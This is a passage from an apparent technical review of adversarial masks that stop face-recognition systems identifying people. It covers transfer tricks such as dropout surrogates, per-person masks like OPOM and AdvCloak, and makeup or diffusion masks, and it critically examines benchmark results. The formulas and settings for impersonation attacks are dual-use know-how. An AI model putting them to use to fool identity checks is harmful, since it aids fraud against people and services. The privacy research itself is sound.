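An ensemble needs several good networks and the computing power to run them all. DFANet, the method that Zhong and Deng proposed in 2020, makes many variants of one network instead. It uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, while computing the mask. If o is the output of a convolutional layer, DFANet replaces it with

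o′ = m × o

where the multiplication is element by element, and each element of m is 0 with probability p (the drop rate) and 1 otherwise. Every step uses a new random m for each layer. Both photos go through the same thinned network, and so does the gradient on its way back. Over many steps, the mask has to work on a large number of slightly different networks.

The table gives the hit rate for transfer from CASIA-WebFace to MS-Celeb-1M and the average hit rate over the 12 pairings in each of the three grids. All rates are for impersonation at ε = 10.

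| Attack | WebFace to MS-Celeb-1M | Databases | Losses | Architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.95% | 27.8% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| Momentum | 14.52% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| Momentum, input variation | 50.22% | 78.7% | 85.6% | 81.9% |
| Dropout | 25.82% | 63.5% | 64.4% | 48.1% |
| Dropout, momentum | 58.85% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 70.3% |
| Dropout, momentum, input variation | 64.00% | 88.3% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

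How much each remedy seems to contribute depends on the order in which they are added. For the WebFace pair, when input variation is added before dropout, input variation adds 36 points and dropout adds 14. In the opposite order, dropout adds 44 points and input variation adds 5, so their effects evidently overlap a great deal. In attacks on the MS-Celeb-1M network using two other surrogates, adding input variation to dropout and momentum slightly lowered the hit rate, from 87.30% to 86.29% and from 85.31% to 84.86%.

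Combined with momentum, dropout did better than input variation in the database grid but 12 points worse in the architecture grid. Dropout switches off some of a ResNet's outputs without changing its basic architecture, so it may be better at imitating differences in training than differences in architecture.

The plain attack in the table ran for 13 steps, while the attacks with dropout ran for up to 1,500. Zhong and Deng don't give the number of steps for the attacks with momentum and input variation but no dropout.

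For the plain and momentum attacks, the mismatch hardly matters, because more steps barely changed their hit rates. It could matter for input variation, which kept improving with more steps. If the 50.22% came from a short run, some of the 14-point gain attributed to dropout came from running longer. In the test that varied the number of steps, the version with dropout did worse than the version without it at first and overtook it only in longer runs.

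The drop rate test is a fairer comparison because every setting, including a drop rate of zero, ran for 1,500 steps. As the drop rate increased from zero, the hit rate rose and then fell. Dropout therefore helps when the step counts are equal, though probably less than some comparisons in the table suggest.

The best drop rate depends on the network. Zhong and Deng used 0.1 for ResNet-50 and SENet-50, 0.05 for Inception-ResNet and 0.025 for MobileNet. The thinned networks are nearly identical if the rate is too low, but if it is too high they can no longer recognize faces and their gradients become useless.

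The distance measurements support the overfitting explanation. Dropout and input variation both increased the altered photo's distance from the goal on the surrogate but reduced it on the targets. With all three remedies, the distance was almost the same on the surrogate as on the targets. That leaves little overfitting to remove, so further progress on these networks would have to come from a stronger attack.

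Dropout also helped with dodging. On two other photo sets and nine target networks, it beat the Skip Gradient Method, which changes how gradients flow through a ResNet's shortcut connections. Both attacks ran for 1,500 steps, and Zhong and Deng had tuned that method on one of the two photo sets, so a lack of tuning can't explain the result. Adding dropout to an ensemble that already used momentum and input variation gave a smaller gain, 2 to 5 points on the commercial service Face++.

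### Hiding parts of the face

Landmark-guided cutout, from Yang and colleagues, blanks out small squares of the photo while computing the gradient:

g_new = μ·g_old + ∇D(M × photo) / ‖∇D(M × photo)‖₁

At each step, software picks four facial landmarks at random and centres a 7 by 7 pixel square on each. Here M is a grid that is 0 inside these squares and 1 everywhere else. The squares cover at most 1.6% of a 112 by 112 photo and don't appear in the finished image. This is meant to make the mask rely less on the areas that matter most to the surrogate.

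With 100 steps and ε = 8 for each iterative method, landmark-guided cutout transferred better than momentum alone for both dodging and impersonation. It also improved attacks that already used input variation.

Yang and colleagues also tested randomly placed squares to check whether the landmarks matter, and the landmark version did better. They write that both versions hid the same total area, but the sizes they give don't match. Four squares with 7-pixel sides cover up to 196 pixels, while the single random square, with 10-pixel sides, covers 100. Unless they used smaller landmark squares for this test, part of the advantage could come from hiding more of the face. They also found that intermediate numbers and sizes of squares worked best.

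In tests by Wang and colleagues, similar methods made attacks on object classifiers only slightly more successful. Momentum alone had an average success rate of 38.3%. Learnable Patch-wise Mask, which hides the regions that a particular network relies on, reached 39.7%, and MaskBlock, which hides one block of the image at a time, reached 41.8%. Random resizing and padding reached 49.6%. Hiding regions may work better for faces, because the important regions are in nearly the same place in every aligned photo, but these results are a reason not to expect much from hiding alone.

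### Varying the surrogate's parameters

Diverse Parameters Augmentation (DPA) goes further than dropout by training new surrogates. According to *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, which introduced DPA in 2024, earlier methods of this kind always started from a network's pre-trained parameters, which kept the resulting surrogates similar. DPA starts from more varied parameters, saves copies of the network at intermediate points in training, and uses each copy as a surrogate.

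DPA then makes these surrogates harder to fool. While the attack changes the photo to push the embedding in one direction, DPA adds small changes to the network's internal feature maps that push it in the opposite direction. The mask has to overcome these changes on all the surrogates together, so a mask that succeeds should have some margin when used against an unknown network.

DPA should help for the same reason an ensemble does, but copies from related training runs may still share many quirks. DPA also requires the user to train a face network, which takes a large set of labelled faces and far more computation than running a finished one. A fair test would compare DPA with dropout and with an ensemble of public networks, using the same total computation for each.

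*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) cites DPA as an example of recent progress on transfer. Wang and colleagues tested a related approach on object classifiers, sampling surrogates from the range of parameter values that fit the training data well. Its average success rate was 74.1%, the highest of the eight ensemble methods they tested.

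### What happens to gains under equal conditions

Papers that propose a new attack usually report that it beats older ones. Wang and colleagues tested such claims for object classifiers by running more than a hundred attacks in a common framework. Most of the attacks used the same surrogate and budget, with ten steps for untargeted attacks. The team averaged success rates over 13 targets, including the surrogate itself and five defended systems.

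Many methods did not show the improvements reported for them. VMI-FGSM, an older method that adjusts each gradient using gradients from nearby versions of the image, averaged 52.7%. Of the 21 gradient-based methods listed after it, ten scored lower, and three of those scored below ordinary momentum. Some later methods scored much higher, up to 77.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to unfair comparisons in the original papers, which often left out strong older methods.

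Complicated ways of weighting an ensemble didn't do much better than a simple average. The basic ensemble of four convolutional networks fooled four unseen transformers 54.4% of the time on average. Three methods that adjust the surrogates' weights or gradients scored between 54% and 55.3%, and a fourth, which looks for weaknesses common to all the surrogates, scored 39.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive weighting outperforms simple averaging, but these results don't support that conclusion.

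Equal settings can also be unfair. Many newer attacks compute several gradients per step, so ten steps can involve far more computation for one method than for another. A fixed limit of ten steps also disadvantages methods that need long runs. Ghost Networks, which also applies dropout to the surrogate, scored 43.9%. That is only about 6 points more than momentum alone, if it used a single surrogate, as the pattern of its results suggests. DFANet was also at a disadvantage in short runs on face networks.

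The ranking of methods on object classifiers may not hold for faces, and there is no equally broad comparison for face masks. Yang and colleagues used the same budget and number of steps for their iterative attacks, but they compared only a few methods.

Tuning can also inflate a method's results. If researchers try several settings on the target networks and report the best, the targets are no longer unseen. Suppose ten settings all have a true success rate of 50%, and each gets its own test on 100 photos. The best of the ten will score about 58% on average, just by chance. Using more photos reduces this error, but the chosen setting may still work better on the tested networks than on others.

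Zhong and Deng don't describe using separate networks to choose the drop rates. Yang and colleagues varied the number and size of their squares on the same 15 networks they used for their main results. The gains from momentum and input variation are too large and consistent for tuning to explain, but smaller gains, such as the 3 points that input variation adds to dropout and momentum in the database grid, are less certain. It would be better to choose all settings on one group of networks, then test once on networks with different architectures and training data.

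File format can affect a comparison because some studies test masks with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files can't store. Yang and colleagues' formula gives a step size of 0.12 at ε = 8 and 100 steps, so saving the photo can round many pixel values. Zhong and Deng use steps of exactly 1, so a lossless file preserves their pixel values. Wang and colleagues recommend that studies save the altered images in a standard format before testing them, and that they report how much computation each method needs.

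## One mask for all photos of a person

Most attacks so far compute a new mask for every photo. A person-specific mask has to work on photos the user hasn't taken yet and on a network the user has never seen.

Zhong and Deng introduced OPOM, short for "one person one mask", in 2022. They tested the masks on new photos with the surrogate model and, separately, on the old photos with unseen networks. A more accurate description of the person improved both results. The main tests, like real use, combine new photos with unseen networks.

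### Photos in place of a class label

OPOM makes up for the missing class by describing the person with the embeddings of up to ten clean photos. There are four ways to do this:

- **Single points:** each photo represents only itself, and the mask pushes it away from its own clean version.
- **Class centre:** the average of the embeddings represents the person.
- **Affine hull:** the person is the set of all weighted sums of the embeddings whose weights add up to one. Weights can be negative.
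- **Convex hull:** the weights also have to lie between 0 and 1, so every point in the set is an ordinary weighted average.

With two photos, the convex hull is the line segment between their embeddings, and the affine hull is the endless line through them.

For n photos x_1 to x_n, the convex-hull version of OPOM solves

maximize Σ_i min over a_i of ‖F a_i − f(x_i + δ)‖

subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value, where the weights in each a_i are at least 0 and add up to 1

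The columns of the matrix F are the clean embeddings, so F a_i is a weighted average of them. In each step, a standard solver finds the average closest to each masked photo's embedding. The attack then holds the weights a_i fixed, adds up the distances and takes the usual step along the gradient's sign. All the photos share the same δ, so a change that helps one photo but harms the others tends to be outweighed in the sum.

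A two-dimensional example shows why the description of the person matters. Suppose photo A's embedding points at −30 degrees and photo B's at +30 degrees. A mask turns photo A's embedding by 80 degrees, either to +50 or to −110. These are the distances that each version of the attack would try to increase:

| Description of the person | Masked photo at +50° | Masked photo at −110° |
|---|---|---|
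| Single point | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Class centre | 0.80 | 1.53 |
| Convex hull | 0.35 | 1.29 |
| Affine hull | 0.22 | 1.21 |

With single points, the two results score the same, although the first puts photo A only 20 degrees from photo B. A search service with photo B in its gallery would probably still find the match. The second result scores higher with the other three descriptions.

The affine hull has a different weakness. It extends so far beyond the photos that it includes points no photo of the person would produce, and the attack wastes effort avoiding them.

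### Results on six networks

Zhong and Deng tested OPOM with ε = 8 on 500 ordinary people and 500 celebrities. None of the test photos had been used to make the masks. The tests on ordinary people are the 10,000 searches described earlier, with one clean photo of the person and 10,000 distractors in the gallery. The celebrity tests worked the same way, with ten photos per person and 13,233 distractors.

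The surrogates were ResNet-50 networks trained on CASIA-WebFace with the softmax, CosFace or ArcFace loss. Three of the six targets represent different losses (ArcFace, CosFace and the related SFace), and the other three represent different architectures. None of the six is a surrogate, so the ArcFace target and the ArcFace surrogate are different models. The table gives Top-1 protection success rates for the ArcFace surrogate and the convex hull.

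| Test | ArcFace | CosFace | SFace | MobileNet | SENet | Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 86.5% | 76.8% | 82.7% | 70.5% | 79.3% | 63.2% |
| Ordinary people, with momentum and DFANet | 90.7% | 82.7% | 87.6% | 81.2% | 86.5% | 72.0% |
| Celebrities | 69.9% | 56.2% | 64.1% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 44.9% |
| Celebrities, with momentum and DFANet | 76.3% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 67.0% | 72.0% | 53.9% |

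The plain masks' protection rate was 13 to 21 percentage points lower for celebrities than for ordinary people. Gallery size can't explain the gap, because a larger gallery should make protection easier. Celebrity photos may vary more in makeup and lighting, and a gallery of other celebrities may contain fewer close matches, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

The softmax surrogate did better than the ArcFace surrogate on MobileNet (79.2%) and SENet (82.9%) but worse on the other four targets.

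Two comparisons show how much of the protection comes from fitting the mask to the person. GD-UAP, which maximizes the responses of a network's internal layers without targeting identity, protected ordinary people less than 3% of the time with the same surrogate and budget, so adding a pattern of this strength is not enough by itself. A single universal mask, computed from everyone's training photos, averaged 46.0% protection over the six target models, compared with 76.5% for OPOM. The gap was smaller among celebrities, where the universal mask averaged 50.4% and OPOM 59.2%, and the universal mask was slightly better on MobileNet.

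The convex hull was the best description of a person in these plain tests, but it beat the class centre by only 0.5 to 1.8 points across all 36 combinations of surrogate, target and photo set. It was ahead in every combination, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Someone writing their own tool could use the class centre, which is a simple average and needs no solver, and lose about one point.

### Unusual photos

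OPOM tends to fail when a new photo looks very different from the training photos. Zhong and Deng show examples of failures with turned heads, different lighting and partly covered faces, but they don't report success rates by pose or lighting, so it isn't clear how many of the failures have these causes.

Pose is a problem because the mask is a fixed pattern. When the head turns, the eyes and nose are no longer under the parts of the pattern computed for them. More varied training photos should help, though a single pattern can only compromise between poses.

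Zhong and Deng tested masks on the television series *Sherlock*. They made masks for the two lead actors from web photos, then applied them to frames from the series, where hair, makeup and lighting could differ. The masks lowered the similarity between the faces in the series and the actors' web photos, and 15 training photos were enough for good protection. The test shows that masks can generalize to new images of a person, but two actors are too few to measure how well they usually do.

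*Protego* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with pose directly. It stores the mask on a flattened map of a three-dimensional face, where each position always corresponds to the same part of the face. For each new photo, software estimates the pose and expression and bends the mask to fit. This requires running an extra network on every photo, so the method is less simple than applying a fixed pattern.

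### Masked photos in the gallery

A more serious failure occurs when the gallery already contains photos with the same mask. With the softmax surrogate and the ArcFace target, OPOM's protection success rate fell from 78.0% to 20.1%. In all 18 pairings of surrogate and target, the reduced rate was between 9.3% and 24.5%.

OPOM's objective moves masked photos away from clean ones but not from each other. If they all move in roughly the same direction, they stay close together and the network can still match them to each other. Wang and colleagues found that photos protected by Chameleon, another person-specific method, were about as far apart as unprotected photos.

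This could easily happen to someone who uses the mask as intended. If they add it to every photo they post, and a search service collects some of those photos under their name, the service could identify them from the next masked photo.

Zhong and Deng tried making several masks per person. Their extended objective keeps masked photos away from the clean ones and also from photos with the other masks. These are the results for the softmax surrogate and the ArcFace target:

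| Masks per person | Clean photo in the gallery | Masked photo in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 20.1% (same mask) |
| 5 | 65.8% | 82.8% (different mask) |
| 10 | 54.7% | 81.4% (different mask) |

Using different masks keeps a person's masked photos from matching each other, but it weakens each mask against clean photos because the mask has to meet more requirements within the same small perturbation budget. With only five masks, the sixth photo also has to reuse one, and it may then match an earlier photo with the same mask.

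*AuraMask* (2026) protects photos with visible artistic filters and has the same weakness. It reports that a network matches two photos more easily when both have the same filter, and suggests varying the protection by choosing from its 40 filters.

Protego trains a single mask to spread the masked photos apart. Its loss favours a large determinant of the Gram matrix, a table of the cosine similarities between all the masked photos in a batch. For two photos with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0.19 when c is 0.9 and peaks at 1 when c is 0. The optimization therefore favours masks that lower the similarity the network computes even between photos of the same person.

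For a person with N photos in the gallery, Wang and colleagues measured the share of the top N search results that showed that person. A lower share means better protection. For 20 celebrities, the average was 71.7% without masks, at most 1.1% when only the probes or only the gallery photos had masks, and 18.1% when both did.

That is a large improvement, but the test conditions favoured the attack. The budget was about 16, twice OPOM's, and the attack used nine surrogates. Several shared the target's architecture or training database, and some shared both.

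### One mask or one per photo

A person-specific mask protects less well than a mask made for each photo. *AdvCloak* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) presents a person-specific method of the same name and compares it with other methods of both kinds on the same six targets.

| Method | Time per person | Time per photo | Average protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic feature-level attack, one mask per photo | – | 1.65 s | 89.2% |
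| LowKey, one mask per photo | – | 2.35 s | 89.6% |
| AdvFaces, one mask per photo | – | 0.01 s | 88.1% |
| OPOM, convex hull | 2.81 s | almost none | 71.2% |
| AdvCloak, convex hull | 0.05 s | almost none | 79.8% |
| GAP, one mask for everyone | – | almost none | 27.6% |

The usual argument for a person-specific mask is that it saves computing time. The image-specific methods that Zhong and Deng tested took 6.69 to 41.20 seconds per photo on an ordinary processor. Even the fastest would take almost three hours to process one minute of video at 25 frames per second.

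AdvFaces weakens this argument because it trains a network in advance to produce masks, so a new photo needs only one pass through that network. It takes a hundredth of a second and comes within two points of the slower methods. When such a generator is available, the main advantage of a person-specific mask is that the user needs no face network after the first calculation, so a phone can add the mask to any photo without sending the photo to a server.

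### Improvements on the same test

AdvCloak also uses a generator, which was trained in two stages. It first trained on 50,000 CASIA-WebFace images to make masks for individual photos. It then trained on 16 photos each of 3,000 people to make masks that work across a person's photos. To protect a new person, AdvCloak generates a mask from each of their photos and averages the masks. A second network, trained to tell masked photos from originals, pushes the generator toward changes that look natural.

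To compare the masks fairly, Liu and colleagues scaled them all to the same overall strength, a Euclidean length of 1,200. For a 112 by 112 colour photo, a mask that changed every value by 8 would have a length of about 1,552, so a length of 1,200 corresponds to a typical change of about 6. The weaker masks probably explain why OPOM averaged 71.3% here, down from 76.5% in the original test.

In *Enhancing Generalization of Invisible Facial Privacy Cloak via Gradient Accumulation*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) kept OPOM's objective but changed how the attack optimizes it. OPOM averages the gradients of all the training photos before each step. They argue that this can produce a mask that works very well on those photos and the surrogate but fails when either changes slightly. Using one photo at a time adds helpful randomness, but the sign rule then discards too much information.

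Suppose the gradient for one pixel is −0.01 on one photo and 1.00 on the next. With a separate step for each photo, the pixel moves down by 1 and then up by 1, so the steps cancel even though the second gradient is 100 times larger in magnitude. Adding the gradients first gives 0.99, so the pixel moves up.

Gradient accumulation combines the two approaches. Starting from the current mask, the attack takes a series of trial steps, each using one randomly chosen photo, and adds up the gradients. It then returns to the starting mask and takes one real step in the direction of the sign of the summed gradients. With ten photos, about 40 trial steps per real step gave nearly the full benefit. This requires four times as many gradient calculations as OPOM, but the gain remained when Liu and colleagues gave OPOM the same number of calculations.

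The table shows Top-1 rates for ordinary people, again with the ArcFace surrogate and the convex hull. The first two rows use masks of length 1,200 and the last two use ε = 8, so the AdvCloak rate is not directly comparable with the gradient accumulation rates.

| Method | ArcFace | CosFace | SFace | MobileNet | SENet | Inception-ResNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPOM, scaled | 83.0% | 71.3% | 77.9% | 64.4% | 74.3% | 56.8% | 71.3% |
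| AdvCloak, scaled | 81.1% | 75.9% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Gradient accumulation | 91.1% | 83.0% | 87.5% | 79.2% | 85.8% | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| Gradient accumulation, momentum and DFANet | 95.1% | 90.9% | 93.8% | 90.2% | 93.3% | 82.0% | 90.9% |

Most of AdvCloak's gain was on MobileNet and Inception-ResNet, where OPOM was weakest. On the ArcFace target, AdvCloak was slightly worse than OPOM. AdvFaces+, which averages the image-specific masks that AdvFaces makes for a person, reached 73.3%, so part of the gain comes from using a generator rather than from person-specific training.

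AdvCloak's comparison with OPOM also left out momentum and DFANet. In the original OPOM test, the two added 10.7 points on MobileNet and 8.8 on Inception-ResNet, so AdvCloak's lead over a well-tuned OPOM could be much smaller than 8.5 points.

The best evidence that transfer has improved since OPOM is for gradient accumulation. The comparison kept the photos, surrogates, targets, budget and number of real steps the same. The average rose from 76.5% to 82.6% for the plain attack, and from 83.5% to 90.9% with momentum and DFANet. Gains with the other two surrogates were 5 to 9 points. However, the comparison covers only the ordinary people, and the celebrities were much harder to protect. Even at 90.9%, someone who posts 20 masked photos should expect the search to identify them in about two.

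The better calculations have made the description of the person almost irrelevant, at least for ordinary people. With the ArcFace surrogate, these are the average rates for single points and the convex hull:

| Calculation | Single points | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.1% | 76.5% |
| Momentum and DFANet | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| Gradient accumulation | 81.5% | 82.6% |
| All three | 90.6% | 90.9% |

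A plausible explanation is that the convex hull also reduces overfitting. It brings several photos into each comparison, so the gradient depends less on the quirks of any one photo. The convex hull therefore adds less when other methods are already reducing overfitting.

### Choosing surrogates instead of modelling the person

*Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (Chow, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents P3-Mask, the mask produced by the Chameleon system. Chameleon compares each masked photo only with its own clean version, as in the single-point method, and relies on a well-chosen pair of surrogates. It also includes resizing and rounding when it computes the mask.

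Chow and colleagues prefer surrogates whose mistakes overlap least, which they measure by taking the photos that one network gets wrong and checking how often the other networks get them wrong too. The best pair was an EfficientNet and a ResNet-50 trained on different databases, and the worst was a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 trained on the same one. On the four networks that belonged to neither pair, masks made with the best pair succeeded 94.5% of the time on average, compared with 77.2% for the worst pair. Masks from the worst pair succeeded on the EfficientNet only 11.4% of the time, even though all three networks were trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

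With the best pair, P3-Mask protected ten celebrities 90.7% to 97.4% of the time on six unseen networks. These rates aren't comparable to OPOM's because the masks were on the gallery photos, the probes were clean, and the budget was about 16. There were 78 to 113 training photos of each celebrity, and all eight networks used the ArcFace loss.

About a fifth of each person's gallery photos in the test were not used to make the mask. If even one of these had remained the closest match to a probe, the protection would have failed.

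Chow and colleagues also ran OPOM in their own set-up with the same budget, and P3-Mask did clearly better. But the two methods differ in their surrogates, their handling of resizing and their image-quality limits, so the result doesn't show which of these differences helped.

Anyone who has the mask can also easily undo it. Chow and colleagues treat this as a feature, because the user can give the mask to a trusted service, which reverses it and recognizes the photos normally. For one user, this raised recognition from 6.8% to 100%. Being easy to undo is also a risk for any fixed mask, because someone who gets both the clean and masked versions of a single photo can subtract one from the other to recover most of the pattern and remove it from all the other photos.

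### Starting from a single photo

FaceCloak (Yahn et al., 2026) needs only one real photo. It computes the photo's ArcFace embedding and passes it to Arc2Face, an image generator that produces new faces with the same identity. Eight synthetic photos with different poses, expressions and lighting replace OPOM's training photos. The attack pushes their embeddings toward the most distant face in a gallery and away from the nearest one.

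With the ArcFace surrogate, FaceCloak averaged 85.4% on the ordinary people and 80.9% on the celebrities. Yahn and colleagues report that it beats OPOM and AdvCloak, but their comparison has several problems:

- They copied the older results instead of rerunning the methods. In the table for ordinary people, OPOM's rates under the ArcFace surrogate are really those for its softmax surrogate, which lowers its average from 76.5% to 74.2%.
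- The OPOM rates under the other two surrogates come from the AdvCloak test, with its weaker masks.
- FaceCloak's limit of 32 for selected pixels is four times OPOM's.
- The last target is an "IR50" network, while the older rates in that column are for Inception-ResNet. FaceCloak's largest gains are in this column.

FaceCloak's test was harder than OPOM's in one respect. Its gallery held all the person's other photos instead of just one, so the mask had more chances to fail.

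Excluding the mismatched column, FaceCloak with the ArcFace surrogate averages 83.2% on the five remaining targets. On targets with the same names, OPOM averages 79.2%, and OPOM with gradient accumulation averages 85.3% under the stricter budget. These results therefore don't show that transfer has improved since 2024.

Most of FaceCloak's advantage seems to come from allowing larger changes around the eyes, nose and mouth. Without the special treatment of selected pixels, it averaged 76.6% on the ordinary people. Allowing the larger changes raised the average to 85.8%, and the other two additions raised it only to 86.8%.

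FaceCloak's more useful result is that synthetic photos work about as well as real ones, so a person may need to supply fewer photos. Yahn and colleagues made masks from eight real or eight synthetic photos and compared them at several levels of image quality. The masks made from real photos gave slightly better protection on the surrogate, but the two kinds performed equally well on five other networks. In a separate test, increasing the number of synthetic photos from two to eight raised the average protection rate from 68.8% to 75.0%, and using 64 raised it only to 75.8%.

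## Comparisons of noise, makeup and generated-image masks

Makeup and generated-image masks allow even larger changes than FaceCloak because they don't limit how much each pixel can change. Instead, a generative model redraws part of the face, and the result has to look natural.

Such masks should transfer better for two main reasons. First, *DiffAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting how much each pixel can change also limits the strength of the attack. Second, *Adv-TGD* changes broad features, such as the jawline, instead of adding fine noise, and networks that respond differently to fine noise may still process the shape of a jaw similarly. The first reason makes comparisons difficult, because a mask that changes the photo more should work better whatever its style.

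### Steering toward a decoy

*Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) introduces TIP-IM, a pixel-noise method that later papers on makeup and diffusion use as a baseline. A mask that only hides the user's identity may cause a search to name a random stranger, so TIP-IM is designed to control whom the software mistakes the user for. It steers each photo toward one of ten decoy faces, which could be computer-generated or belong to people who have agreed to this use.

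The user doesn't know which photos the search service holds, so TIP-IM uses other photos of the decoys and the user's own photo as stand-ins for the gallery. For a photo x, a decoy's photo t and a surrogate f, it solves

minimize ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖² − ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² subject to |δ_i| ≤ 12

If the embeddings of the masked photo (m), the user (f(x)) and the decoy (f(t)) all have length one, the objective equals 2 m·f(x) − 2 m·f(t). The mask therefore moves the photo's embedding away from the user's and toward the decoy's with equal weight. If the user's and decoy's embeddings are at a right angle, the best possible result has a cosine of 0.71 with the decoy and −0.71 with the user. Plain impersonation would aim for 1 with the decoy and 0 with the user.

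At each of its 50 iterations, TIP-IM tries a step toward each of ten decoy identities and keeps the most successful one. With ArcFace as the surrogate, a decoy was the top match 36.6% of the time on average across five unseen networks. The rate was 17.6% for a version that moved toward the centre of the ten decoys instead.

The main test used one masked photo each of 500 people from LFW. The gallery held about 10,000 photos, including the users' other photos and different photos of the decoys. A second test used MegaFace, with more than 50,000 gallery photos. These are the results for the ArcFace surrogate:

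| Result | MobileFace | ResNet-50 | FaceNet | SphereFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decoy is the top match, LFW | 69.8% | 56.0% | 32.8% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| A decoy is the top match, MegaFace | 60.1% | 51.4% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| The right person is not the top match, LFW | 79.4% | 70.4% | 73.4% | 85.2% | 84.0% |

Across all 15 pairings of three surrogates with unseen target models, the top match was the wrong person 80.2% of the time, but was a decoy only 32.4% of the time. The rate above 95% in the paper's abstract comes from tests with full access to the target model. The paper gives no rates for unmasked photos, so some of the apparent protection may be ordinary recognition errors.

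With the larger gallery, the decoy rate fell in 14 of the 15 pairings, and the average dropped from 32.4% to 28.0%. A decoy has to be closer than every stranger in the gallery, so adding strangers makes targeted protection harder, though it should make dodging easier. The two tests also used different photos, so gallery size may not explain the whole drop.

Choosing among decoys helps much less with dodging than with getting a face matched to a decoy. Yang and colleagues adapted an older noise attack to use the same decoys as TIP-IM. With ArcFace as the surrogate, the older attack produced a match to a decoy 10.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% for TIP-IM. In the dodging test, the older attack scored 73.7% and TIP-IM scored 78.5%.

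TIP-IM also has an optional penalty to improve the appearance of masked photos. It grows with the statistical difference between a batch of masked photos and a batch of real ones. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 3 increased SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, from 0.65 to 0.78 with the ArcFace surrogate. The decoy rate generally fell as SSIM rose.

### Makeup from a reference photo

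DiffAM hides the attack in makeup copied from another photo. It uses diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise from pictures. It edits a photo by adding some noise and then removing it with the model, guided by other objectives.

Sun and colleagues start with a photo y of someone wearing the desired makeup. They train a diffusion model to remove the makeup, using CLIP to compare pictures with text. The model learns to move the picture in the direction from "face with makeup" to "face without makeup", which produces a barefaced copy ŷ. The difference E(y) − E(ŷ), where E is CLIP's image encoder, represents this particular makeup more precisely than a phrase such as "red lipstick".

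A second diffusion model then puts the makeup on the user's photo x. Its training combines three objectives for the result x′:

- **Makeup:** reduce 1 − cos(E(x′) − E(x), E(y) − E(ŷ)), and match the reference colours in three regions of the face.
- **Impersonation:** reduce the average of 1 − cos(f_k(x′), f_k(t)) over the surrogates f_k, where t is a photo of the chosen person.
- **Appearance:** keep everything else close to the original.

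Sun and colleagues train this model on 200 photos and then apply it to new ones. They add only a little noise, because a diffusion model generates the layout of a face first and details such as makeup last. When they added more noise, the facial features also changed.

### Regenerating part of the face

*Adv-TGD* uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, to redraw the face itself. It leaves the generator's weights unchanged and trains small added layers, called adapters, for each pair of user and chosen person. Each round works as follows:

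1. An encoder compresses the user's aligned photo into a smaller array of numbers, z.
2. The software adds a fixed amount of noise n, giving z_t = √α·z + √(1 − α)·n, where α sets the proportion of the original that remains.
3. The generator estimates the noise as n̂. For a model of this type, the cleaned version is ẑ = (z_t − √(1 − α)·n̂)/√α.
4. The software keeps ẑ inside an editable region and z outside it. The region covers the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, plus the pixels that most affect the surrogates.
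5. A decoder turns the blend into a picture, the surrogates compare it with the chosen person, and the adapters change to improve the match.

The main part of the identity loss is

average over k of max(0, τ_k + Δ − s_k)

where s_k is the cosine with the chosen person on surrogate k, τ_k is that network's threshold and Δ is a safety margin. A surrogate stops contributing to this part once it accepts the photo with room to spare. Other parts keep moving the embedding toward the chosen person and penalize similarity to the user. After 65 rounds, the software blends the new face into the original photo. In one test, this took about 88 seconds per photo on an A100, a data-centre processor.

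### The four-model benchmark

Most papers on these masks use the same kind of test. The photos are high-quality portraits from collections such as CelebA-HQ, FFHQ and LADN. IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace each serve in turn as the target, with the other three as surrogates. The attack succeeds if the target accepts the photo as the chosen person at a nominal FAR of 0.01, which is ten times as lenient as in Zhong and Deng's tests.

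*Adv-TGD* (June 2026) has one of the newest comparisons, using 1,000 photos each from CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, with five chosen people. The table averages the hit rates from the two datasets. TI-DIM is an older noise attack, P3-Mask is the noise mask from the Chameleon system, and the competing makeup and generated-image methods date from 2023 to 2025.

| Mask | Type | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace | Average |
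|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.7% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| TI-DIM | Noise | 38.2% | 62.2% | 13.8% | 51.5% | 41.4% |
| TIP-IM | Noise | 42.4% | 60.5% | 48.0% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| P3-Mask | Noise | 71.1% | 81.8% | 57.3% | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| CLIP2Protect | Makeup | 48.4% | 81.2% | 42.5% | 72.7% | 61.2% |
| DFPP | Makeup | 48.8% | 83.1% | 47.3% | 73.8% | 63.3% |
| DiffAM | Makeup | 63.7% | 87.3% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 74.4% |
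| Adv-Diffusion | Generated | 50.3% | 79.3% | 31.9% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| TCA² | Generated | 53.1% | 76.8% | 41.2% | 72.1% | 60.8% |
| Adv-CPG | Generated | 76.1% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 88.9% | 79.5% |
| DiffAIM | Generated | 81.4% | 90.7% | 66.2% | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| Adv-TGD | Generated | 89.7% | 94.7% | 63.4% | 95.8% | 85.9% |

The best generated-image masks have the highest averages, but P3-Mask, a noise method, has a higher average than four of the eight makeup and generated-image methods. Chow and colleagues designed P3-Mask for dodging, and *Adv-TGD* doesn't explain how it adapted the method for impersonation.

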